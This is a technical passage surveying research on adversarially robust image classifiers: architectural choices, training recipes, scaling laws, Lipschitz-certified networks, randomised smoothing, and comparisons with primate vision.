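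Later studies support this finding. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained 343 networks with different depths and 512 with different widths. Adding blocks or filters did not reliably improve robustness. The best networks had about half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the others, and for a fixed amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. Robust accuracy peaked when the number of blocks was about 70% of the sum of blocks and widening factors, and fell quickly beyond that.

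On ImageNet, *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divided each stage's width by its number of blocks and averaged this ratio over all stages but the last. For ResNet-50, the average is (64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6)/3 = 32. The most robust networks in the paper's random sample had average ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. The paper's own design has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages and an average ratio of 9. Its last stage is very small, as in the best CIFAR networks.

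### Building up a more robust ResNet-50

Peng and colleagues then made three more changes to the same network. The table shows its percentage accuracy on ImageNet after each change, under ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. They trained all the networks with a fast, single-step form of adversarial training.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7 | 56.1 | 30.6 |
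| With new depths and widths | 25.8 | 57.9 | 33.9 |
| With a new stem | 25.9 | 58.0 | 34.9 |
| With squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2 | 60.2 | 36.4 |
| With SiLU in place of ReLU | 26.2 | 62.0 | 39.7 |

They trained each version three times, and the runs differed by only a few tenths of a point. Clean accuracy also rose at every step, so some of the improvement comes from a better classifier in general. The size of each gain also depends on the order in which the changes are added. When each was added alone to a plain ResNet-50, the new stem raised accuracy under PGD by 2.5 points, about twice its gain in the table, and squeeze-and-excitation raised it by 2.1, about one and a half times its gain in the table.

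The redesigned ResNet-50 also did better in a stronger test. After multi-step adversarial training, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.1%, compared with 35.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 39.8% for an ordinary ResNet-101, which has nearly twice as many parameters.

However, networks with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of computation. A network that shrinks the picture later processes larger grids, which takes more computation without adding parameters. RobArch-S, an earlier network from the same group, has about as many parameters as ResNet-50 but needs 6.3 billion operations per picture, compared with 4.1 billion for ResNet-50. Some of the nine points may therefore come from extra computation.

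### Smooth activation functions

The ReLU has a kink at zero. Its slope is 0 for an input of −0.01 and 1 for an input of +0.01, so a tiny change to a picture can switch a unit's gradient on or off. The SiLU is a smooth alternative:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Its slope at the same two points is about 0.495 and 0.505. When the gradient changes gradually, each PGD step and each weight update during training is a better guide to the next. Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed smooth activation functions for adversarial training in 2020, after experiments on ImageNet.

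Peng and colleagues found that replacing every ReLU in a plain ResNet-50 with a SiLU raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points, and GELU, another smooth function, raised it by 2.5. A version of the ReLU with an adjustable slope but the same kink made almost no difference, which suggests that smoothness matters more than flexibility. Masking probably doesn't explain these gains, because a smoother network should be easier to attack with gradients, whereas the saturating units of Nayebi and Ganguli made such attacks harder.

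On CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the benefit of smooth activation functions depended on the training recipe. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that under a basic recipe of 100 passes through the training data, smooth functions were no better than the ReLU in most cases. With 400 passes and averaging of the weights over time, SiLU gave a meaningful improvement on CIFAR-10, but it also needed a particular setting for weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small. An experimenter who tried SiLU with settings tuned for the ReLU could easily conclude that it doesn't work.

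### Squeeze-and-excitation

A squeeze-and-excitation block lets a network adjust the strength of whole channels. It averages each channel's responses over the image, passes the averages through two small layers, and multiplies each channel by its resulting number between 0 and 1. The first layer's width is the number of channels divided by r, the reduction ratio.

Results differ on whether this helps. Huang, Lu and colleagues added standard blocks with r = 16 to a large CIFAR-10 network, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 57.5% to 56.9%. They suspected that the blocks were suppressing or amplifying channels too strongly. Adding a shortcut around each block, so that the original responses also passed through, raised accuracy to 57.9%. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues used the standard block with r = 4 and gained two points.

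They attribute the disagreement to the reduction ratio, r, because larger values made their wide ResNet less robust. This explains only part of it, since in their own tests the blocks did worse than no blocks only when r was above 32, while the other team saw a loss at 16. That loss was only 0.6 points, so differences in the networks and training recipes could account for it.

### The stem

The stem is the first part of the network, which turns a large picture into a smaller grid of responses. ResNet-50's stem, which the VOneBlock replaces, shrinks the picture fourfold in each direction with a convolution and a pooling step. A vision transformer's stem divides the picture into patches that usually don't overlap.

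Peng and colleagues tried 4×4 patches with different amounts of overlap. With no overlap, robust accuracy was 31.7%. Moving the window three, two and one pixels at a time raised it to 32.4%, 32.8% and 33.2%. A convolution that left part of the downsampling to the next stage scored 33.1%. They attribute the gains to the overlap and the more gradual downsampling, and the steady rise in accuracy as overlap increased supports the role of overlap. Widening the stem from 64 to 96 filters added 1.5 percentage points with only about 10,000 extra parameters.

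In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that changing a network's stem, its first layers, improved robustness much more against attacks the network had not trained on. They trained two versions of ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, against L∞ changes of 4/255. One had a stem that divides the image into patches, and the other had a stem of two overlapping convolutions. The convolutional stem raised accuracy under AutoAttack with the same L∞ budget only from 37.1% to 37.6%, but raised it from 28.9% to 40.2% under L2 attacks with a budget of 2, and from 8.8% to 18.6% under L1 attacks. The same change helped two other architectures in the same way. It reduces adversarial training's known weakness against unseen types of attack, although Singh and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

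### Normalisation

Normalisation layers rescale a network's responses to keep them in a steady range. At test time, batch normalisation uses fixed averages collected over many training pictures. Instance normalisation calculates new averages for every picture, so an attacker who changes the picture also changes the rescaling.

In the tests by Huang, Lu and colleagues, batch normalisation had the best average rank. Replacing it with instance normalisation lowered AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.4% to 49.3%, although clean accuracy stayed the same. On Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 16.3% to 8.2%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 42.1% to 17.3%, so that network had trained badly. Batch normalisation can't be essential, because some of the most robust ImageNet networks in these studies are ConvNeXts and vision transformers, which use a different normalisation method.

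### Letting a program choose the architecture

Testing features one at a time is slow, and some researchers have automated the work. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) trained one very large network that contained many smaller ones, extracted some of these as candidates, trained each briefly and measured its accuracy under attack. Patterns in the best candidates led to a family of networks named RobNets.

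Huang, Lu and colleagues later trained a RobNet and several rivals with the same recipe and tested them with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The RobNet scored 47.5%, below an ordinary WRN-28-10 of similar size at 51.7%. RACL and AdvRush, two networks found by later automated searches, scored 51.4% and 52.9%. The team's own hand-designed network, RobustResNet-A1, reached 54.4% with about half as many parameters as any of these. It also beat WRN-70-16, which scored 52.8% with 14 times as many parameters. Automated search may have gained so little because it had mostly looked for better connections within a block, while people set the depth and width of the stages.

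### Transformers and convolutional networks

Vision transformers became popular around 2020, and some early comparisons suggested that they were more robust than convolutional networks. According to Singh and colleagues, Yutong Bai and colleagues argued in 2021 that the two were about equally robust when their sizes and training were similar. AutoAttack results for the ImageNet networks from Bai's team support this for L∞ attacks, where ResNet-50 scored 35.5% and the small transformer ViT-S scored 36.6%. Under L2 attacks, however, the transformer scored 41.4% and the ResNet only 18.2%.

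Singh and colleagues compared ViT-S with ConvNeXt-T and improved the training recipe in steps. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent on ImageNet at 4/255. Each row keeps the changes from the row above.

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T, patches | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S, patches | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 passes | 37.1 | 37.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
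| Start from an ordinary trained network | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| Heavily altered training pictures | 46.5 | 47.5 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| 300 passes | 48.6 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

With a convolutional stem, the ranking changes twice. ConvNeXt leads by three points in the first row, the transformer leads by two in the second, and ConvNeXt leads again in the third. The gap in the last row is 1.4 points. Although both networks used the same recipe in each row, testing only one of these recipes would have suggested a clear winner. The transformer needed longer training before the heavily altered pictures helped it.

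The comparison of stems is fair only in the first row. From the second row on, the networks with convolutional stems had an extra 100 passes of ordinary training, because no pretrained versions existed. The extra training could explain part of the transformer's jump to 44.3%.

Attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer pass information between distant patches, probably doesn't explain the difference between the two. Singh and colleagues also trained a version of ConvNeXt that has the transformer's layout, keeping the grid the same size throughout, but uses convolutions instead of attention. With the first recipe and patches, it scored 31.7%, almost exactly the same as the transformer. In their comparison of large networks, a ConvNeXt from another team scored 55.8%, and the same team's Swin transformer, which uses attention but shrinks the grid in stages, scored 56.2%. Both results suggest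 that shrinking the grid gradually matters more for L∞ robustness than the choice between attention and convolution.

The best type of network also depends on the attack. Among the large networks that Singh and colleagues trained for 250 passes with convolutional stems, ConvNeXt led the transformer under L∞ attacks, 56.1% to 54.7%. But the transformer led under L2 attacks, 56.3% to 49.1%, and L1 attacks, 32.1% to 23.3%.

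### Architecture compared with data and computation

Better training improves robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 far more than any of these architectural changes, and it also reduces the gain from those changes. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy in per cent for RobustResNet-A1 and WRN-28-10 under three training recipes, as reported by Huang, Lu and colleagues. The WRN-28-10 scores in the last two rows come from other teams, whose recipes were similar but not identical.

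| Training | WRN-28-10 | RobustResNet-A1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recipe | 51.7 | 54.4 | 2.8 |
| Improved recipe | 57.5 | 59.4 | 1.9 |
| Improved recipe and 500,000 extra pictures | 62.8 | 63.7 | 0.9 |

Adversarial training improved the ordinary network by 11 points, four times the largest gain from the new architecture. Peng and colleagues saw the same pattern with WRN-70-16. Their changes to the architecture added 1.9 points after standard adversarial training, 1.3 when the training set included a million generated images, and 0.4 when it included 50 million. The modified network trained with 50 million scored 71.1%, the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench in 2023, but the unmodified network had already reached 70.7% with the same data.

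An early-2022 copy of the leaderboard by Croce and colleagues shows how much data can matter when the architecture stays the same. One team's WRN-70-16 scored 57.1% without extra images and 65.9% with them. A much smaller ResNet-18, trained on 100 million generated images, scored 58.5%, higher than the WRN-70-16 without extra images. The top five entries were all wide ResNets, a design from 2016.

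Architecture looks more important on ImageNet. The redesigned ResNet-50 gained nine points, while the improved recipe of Singh and colleagues gave ConvNeXt-T 11 to 12 points. However, these networks were not trained on tens of millions of generated images, and the architectural gain might shrink on ImageNet too if they were.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far data and computation can go. They adversarially trained wide ResNets of eight sizes on generated CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted the loss under attack to a formula:

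loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. Better generated pictures lower both B and E. According to the fit, the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. With the same computation, a narrower and deeper network less than a third of its size scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, about a percentage point higher than the previous best. With more computation, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples reached 73.7%, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan later used as their benchmark. Its architecture is standard apart from its depth and SiLU activations.

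The formula predicts that further growth will raise robust accuracy slowly, up to a limit of about 90% even with perfect training pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. This is a long extrapolation, since their best network used only a little over 10²¹ operations.

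The team suggests that the ceiling exists partly because some attacked pictures no longer clearly show their original class. Three members looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and often could not name the original class either. If they got all the other pictures right, they would average about 90% on the full test set. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed what their labels said, and without those the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three colleagues are a small sample, but the results give the explanation some support.

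The formula is based only on wide ResNets, so it does not show how quickly another architecture would improve. Bartoldson and colleagues expect better architectures to need less compute to reach a given accuracy. But if the ceiling on accuracy comes from pictures that no longer match their labels, a better architecture should not raise it.

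## What can be proved from the architecture

Every robust accuracy reported so far is an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. Some networks are designed to limit how quickly their scores can change as the picture changes, which makes it possible to prove a lower bound that holds for every attack within the budget. These proofs cover much smaller perturbations than the usual 8/255, but gradient masking can't inflate the results, because they don't depend on an attack failing.

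### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

A network's Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number such that the distance between two pictures' logits is never more than L times the distance between the pictures, with both distances measured in the L2 norm. If L is at most 1, the network is "1-Lipschitz", and its logits never change by more than the picture does.

This limit gives a guarantee for each picture. Suppose "cat" has the highest logit and leads the runner-up, "dog", by a margin m. To change the answer, an attacker has to lower the cat logit by some amount a and raise the dog logit by some amount b, with a + b at least m. The L2 size of that change is at least √(a² + b²), which is smallest when a and b are both m/2, and then equals m/√2. A 1-Lipschitz network can't change its logits that much unless the picture changes at least as much. The prediction is therefore safe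 within

r = m/√2

or m/(√2 · L) for a network with another constant. This r is the certified radius. With logits of 1.3 for cat and 1.1 for dog, the margin is 0.2 and the radius is about 0.141, or 36/255, the radius most often used to compare these networks. Computing it takes a single pass through the network.

A certificate proves that the network's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only pictures that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least the budget.

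A large margin does not prove robustness without a known Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plotted the margins of two networks around one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same picture.

### Building 1-Lipschitz layers

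If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network, because the network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most that the layer can stretch any input. Designers usually want an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects its input and so preserves its length. A layer that shrinks its input also satisfies the limit, but it needlessly reduces the margin, and the effect compounds with depth, so twenty layers that each shrink a difference by 10% leave only 12% of it.

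Training doesn't produce orthogonal matrices by itself. One remedy is to apply this correction several times:

W ← W · ( I + ½(I − WᵀW) )

Each singular value s becomes s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, and settles at 1.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because a convolution applies the same small filter at every position, but the matrix that must be orthogonal describes its effect on the whole image. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) builds orthogonal convolutions from small orthogonal pieces. The Cayley method uses a Fourier transform to split a convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency, then makes each matrix orthogonal with the formula (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ and θ is unconstrained during training. (For complex matrices, the conjugate transpose replaces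 the transpose.) Another method, SOC, uses the matrix exponential of A instead.

The activation function matters too. The ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it sets negative values to zero, which discards any differences between them. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that this limits what a network can compute. If a network's matrices never stretch their inputs, its activation functions act on one value at a time and never decrease, and the slope of the whole network is 1 almost everywhere, then the network is linear and can't compute even the absolute value |x|.

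Their alternative, GroupSort, sorts the values within small groups, so the pair (3, −1) becomes (−1, 3). Sorting only reorders values, so it preserves the length of the vector. A network with GroupSort can compute |x| by sorting x/√2 and −x/√2, subtracting the smaller from the larger, and dividing by √2.

These layers make certificates possible, but large certificates also require training that widens the margins. The loss usually penalises any image whose margin is below √2 · ε, where ε is the target radius.

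### Why an ordinary residual block breaks the bound

A residual block outputs x + f(x), where f stands for its convolutional layers. Even if f is 1-Lipschitz, the triangle inequality gives only

‖(x + f(x)) − (x′ + f(x′))‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ 2 · ‖x − x′‖

The factor of 2 is sometimes exact, because a block with f(x) = x outputs 2x and doubles every difference. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, so the bound for the whole network could reach 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about 0.0001. A trained ResNet probably stretches differences much less than this, but the bound doesn't prove that it does.

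Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, replaced the sum with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)f(x), with α between 0 and 1. Its constant is at most α + (1 − α) = 1. A later design, CPL, keeps the full shortcut and limits the correction instead:

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b)

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the block computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which is x for negative inputs and −x for positive ones. Its slope is always +1 or −1, so it folds the number line without stretching it. With many inputs, the same subtraction multiplies differences along any direction by a factor between −1 and 1. SLL, a related layer, replaces ‖W‖² with a separate scaling factor for each unit.

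The constraint limits expressive power less than one might expect. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that residual networks of this general kind, with ordinary ReLUs, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues note that nobody has proved this for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

### Certificates for L∞ changes

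The same reasoning works for the L∞ norm, but it requires a larger margin. If no logit can change by more than ε, the highest can fall by ε while the second-highest rises by ε, so the margin has to exceed 2ε. For ε = 8/255, that is about 0.063.

A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in L∞ only if the absolute weights of each unit add up to at most 1. The linear classifier in the first section had 3,072 weights of ±0.01, whose absolute values add up to about 31, which is why small changes had such a large combined effect.

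An L∞-distance neuron avoids weighted sums altogether. It stores a reference value wᵢ for each input zᵢ and outputs the largest difference:

u(z) = maxᵢ |zᵢ − wᵢ| + b

If every input moves by at most ε, every difference changes by at most ε, and so does the largest one. A network made only of these neurons is therefore 1-Lipschitz in L∞, whatever its trained values. The drawback is that, for each picture, a neuron's output usually depends on just one input, so the gradient reaches only one of its reference values.

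Most published certificates use L2 and cover only small L∞ changes. Changing n values by at most t each gives an L2 size of at most t√n. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 values, and √3072 ≈ 55.4, so an L2 radius of 36/255 covers L∞ changes of only up to 0.65/255, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary picture file can store. Covering 8/255 would take an L2 radius of 1.74, about twelve times as large. On a 224×224 ImageNet picture, a radius of 36/255 covers L∞ changes of only up to 0.09/255, and a radius of 1 covers up to about 0.66/255. The network may well resist larger L∞ changes, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

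### From Parseval networks to LipNeXt

Cisse and colleagues kept their weight matrices only approximately orthogonal, using one quick correction after each training step, and reported no certified accuracy. Under a single-step gradient attack with a perturbation 1% the size of the image in L2 norm, their wide ResNet was 81.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.6% for the same network without the constraint. Its clean accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the ordinary network's. Results against such a weak attack are little evidence of robustness, so the paper's lasting contribution was its method of controlling each layer.

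Anil and colleagues then made the constraint strict and found a suitable activation function, mainly for networks without convolutions. Later work extended this to convolutional networks and reduced the computation required. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, provides such layers, which take about 10% longer to run than ordinary convolutions on ImageNet.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, as compiled by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) in *LipNeXt*. It includes three designs not yet mentioned. AOL rescales weights to be nearly orthogonal, LiResNet uses linear residual blocks, and BRONet builds orthogonal layers from reflections.

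| Network | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC (2021) | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 |
| CPL (2022) | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| SLL (2023) | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
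| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated pictures | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated pictures | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by about 12 points in five years without extra data. Adding generated images raised it by about eight more, and extra data also helps in adversarial training. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. The certified score of 81.7% is not comparable with the best empirical scores, around 74% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, because the budgets are so different.

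Each block of LipNeXt mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position up, down, left or right, mixes them again, and takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the results. Unlike a ResNet's blocks, it has no shortcuts or convolutional filters. Hu and colleagues chose shifts because they proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all lengths only if its filter has one non-zero value, +1 or −1. A blur, for example, does not preserve all lengths because it erases fine stripes. Without the shifts, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%, since the blocks could no longer combine information from neighbouring positions.

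The simpler blocks let Hu and colleagues train much larger networks. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 49.3% and 37.6%, or 52.3% and 40.7% when trained with generated pictures. LipNeXt used no generated pictures, but its certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of the BRONet that did. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. An ordinary ResNet-50, with about 26 million parameters, classifies roughly 75% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, so the guarantee still means larger networks and much lower clean accuracy.

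Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of these networks. Standard attention multiplies its inputs by each other and has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### When a certificate is wrong

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. They also assume that the program uses the correct Lipschitz constant. The power method, a common way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large.

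Brau and colleagues describe an audit of one published certifier. The certifier appeared to certify a network on 98.42% of the MNIST test pictures at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than such a certificate allows. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates even from a formally verified program that computed the radius exactly, because the network still rounded its results. Someone who controlled the weights could produce false certificates for ordinary test pictures at standard perturbation budgets. Murray's remedy adds a bound on the rounding error to the calculation.

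These failures involved faulty code or deliberately chosen weights, so they don't suggest that the figures in the table are badly wrong. But LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers to save time, and Brau and colleagues warn that its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Its certificates prove robustness only for an idealised version of the network.

### Randomised smoothing

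Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without any constraint on the layers. It starts from any classifier, adds Gaussian noise to the picture many times, and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this vote can't change within an L2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

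where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class, and p_B that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32, or about 82/255.

The proof for two classes uses the classifier that is easiest to fool among those that answer "cat" on 90% of noisy copies. This is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the picture. Moving the picture a distance d towards that boundary lowers the probability of "cat" to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), which stays above one half while d is less than 1.28σ = 0.32. Every other classifier with the same 90% keeps the probability at least this high. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these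 probabilities alone.

Smoothing also controls a Lipschitz constant. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a score that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, even if the original classifier is very erratic.

No one can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. The resulting guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, typically below 0.1%, and requires thousands or tens of thousands of passes through the network per picture. Hu and colleagues say most researchers therefore test on 1,000 pictures or fewer.

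Smoothing still gives better results at larger radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1, with clean accuracy of 67% and 57%. The 37% is almost 15 points above the result for the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt at the same radius. Later versions remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the picture, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports further gains from training the classifier to cope with the diffusion model's errors.

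### What this means for noisy biological front ends

Noise inside a network does not by itself provide a certificate. Cohen's theorem requires Gaussian noise of constant strength on the pixels and a majority vote over many runs. A VOneNet instead adds noise to its simulated V1 responses, with stronger noise where the response is stronger, and classifies each picture in one run. An attacker who changes the picture also changes the strength of the noise, so the theorem doesn't apply.

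Someone could still certify a VOneNet by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking a majority vote of the network's predictions, since the theorem holds for any classifier, including one whose output varies randomly. The proof would then depend on the added noise, and the V1 filters would help only if they made the network better at recognising noisy images.

A front end that added Gaussian noise of constant variance to its responses would be easier to analyse. The theorem would apply to the layers after the noise, and dividing the resulting radius by the front end's Lipschitz constant would give a radius in pixel space. The wavelet network of Su and Kempe adds noise of this kind, so it would be a good candidate, though it would also need a vote over repeated noisy runs.

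R-Blur, the front end that imitates peripheral blur, already adds Gaussian noise to the pixels as its first step. Shah and Raj certified it on 200 pictures each from ImageNet and Ecoset, using 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. They fixed the gaze points in advance, either one in the centre or five spread over the picture, so an attacker could not steer them. For comparison, they also certified an ordinary network trained on noisy pictures. Both networks were trained with noise of σ = 0.125.

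When certification used the same noise as training, which allows radii up to about 0.5, the ordinary network did slightly better. With noise twice as strong, which allows radii up to about 1, R-Blur did better, by more than ten points on ImageNet near the largest radius. Shah and Raj conclude that R-Blur performs better under conditions it was not trained for. But its advantage appears only against a baseline trained for a smaller radius. Anyone who wanted certificates at a radius of 1 would train the ordinary network on stronger noise, and Cohen and colleagues got their best result at that radius with σ = 0.5.

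R-Blur trained without noise kept more than half of its certified accuracy, probably because blur averages noise away. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels divides the strength of independent pixel noise by about 35, so most of the picture reaches the network almost free of noise. This supports the claim that the blur is useful, although plain denoising would have a similar effect.

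Shah and Raj also found that R-Blur's certified accuracy at radii near 0.5 and 1 was close to its accuracy under attack at the same budgets. This makes severe gradient masking less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the certificates apply to a vote over 100,000 noisy copies, while the attacks targeted a network with a single fixed draw of noise.

### How large a smooth network has to be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit that applies to almost any architecture. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d input values. Under the assumptions below, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

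√(nd/p)

A network needs roughly n parameters to fit n training examples, but its Lipschitz constant is then around √d, where d is the number of values in each example. Keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 values each, so fitting them takes roughly 50,000 parameters, and fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about 150 million. These estimates leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they are not exact thresholds.

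The proof starts from one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. When the input dimension d is large, the function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it is very unlikely to match random labels. The chance that it matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

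The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions are nearly constant on typical inputs, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.
- The labels contain some noise, and the network fits the training data more closely than that noise should allow, so it has memorised part of it.
- The parameters are not extremely large, and the network's output changes smoothly with them.

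Real photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry in all their pixel dimensions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that without this assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training before the network memorises noise also avoids the bound. Their main theorem concerns squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later work that extends such laws to common classification losses.

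Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They call this rough estimate speculative, and it assumes that the pictures have an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than their number of values. The largest LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters, and its results were still improving with size. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network from 64 million to 1 billion parameters raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers, at a fixed width, made no difference.

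The law sets a minimum size for a robust network, but exceeding that size doesn't guarantee robustness. The law also doesn't distinguish between architectures of the same size, so it is consistent with the finding that a well-designed network can be more robust than one with many times more parameters after the same adversarial training.

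## Comparisons with brains and human observers

Designers who copy the eye or the visual cortex usually assume that human vision resists small adversarial perturbations, and that a network that works more like the brain will too. Fort argues that a network hasn't really failed if the attack also changes what people see. Researchers have tested parts of these ideas by recording brain activity in monkeys and by showing people images altered by attacks.

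### Networks that predict V1 cells are harder to fool

Before building the VOneBlock, Dapello and colleagues compared 30 ImageNet networks with macaque V1. They used recordings from 102 V1 cells in monkeys viewing 450 pictures of textures and noise. For each network, they used nine-tenths of the pictures to fit each cell's response as a weighted combination of the network's responses, then predicted the cell's response to the remaining tenth. The network's V1 score is the share of the variation in the cells' responses that these predictions explain.

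Networks with higher V1 scores were more accurate under PGD attack (r = 0.85), and the scores accounted for about 72% of the variation in that accuracy. The three adversarially trained networks among the 30 had the highest V1 scores and were hardly affected by the attacks. Without them, the correlation was 0.73, which accounts for about 53% of the variation. Clean accuracy does not explain the pattern, because dividing each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94.

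The perturbations were tiny, with budgets of 1/1020 for L∞, 0.15 for L2 and 40 for L1. An L2 change of 0.15, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour picture, moves each value by about a tenth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. With budgets four times larger, the correlation over all 30 networks was still 0.82, but the ordinary networks differed much less from one another, so that figure probably depends heavily on the three adversarially trained networks.

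Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the comparison with 118 networks and 106 tests from Brain-Score, a library that scores networks against neural recordings, human behaviour and engineering tasks. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack at three budgets from 0.25/255 to 1/255. A network's average score on the neural tests explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. The average behavioural score explained 7% at the smallest budget and had no significant relationship with robustness at the other two.

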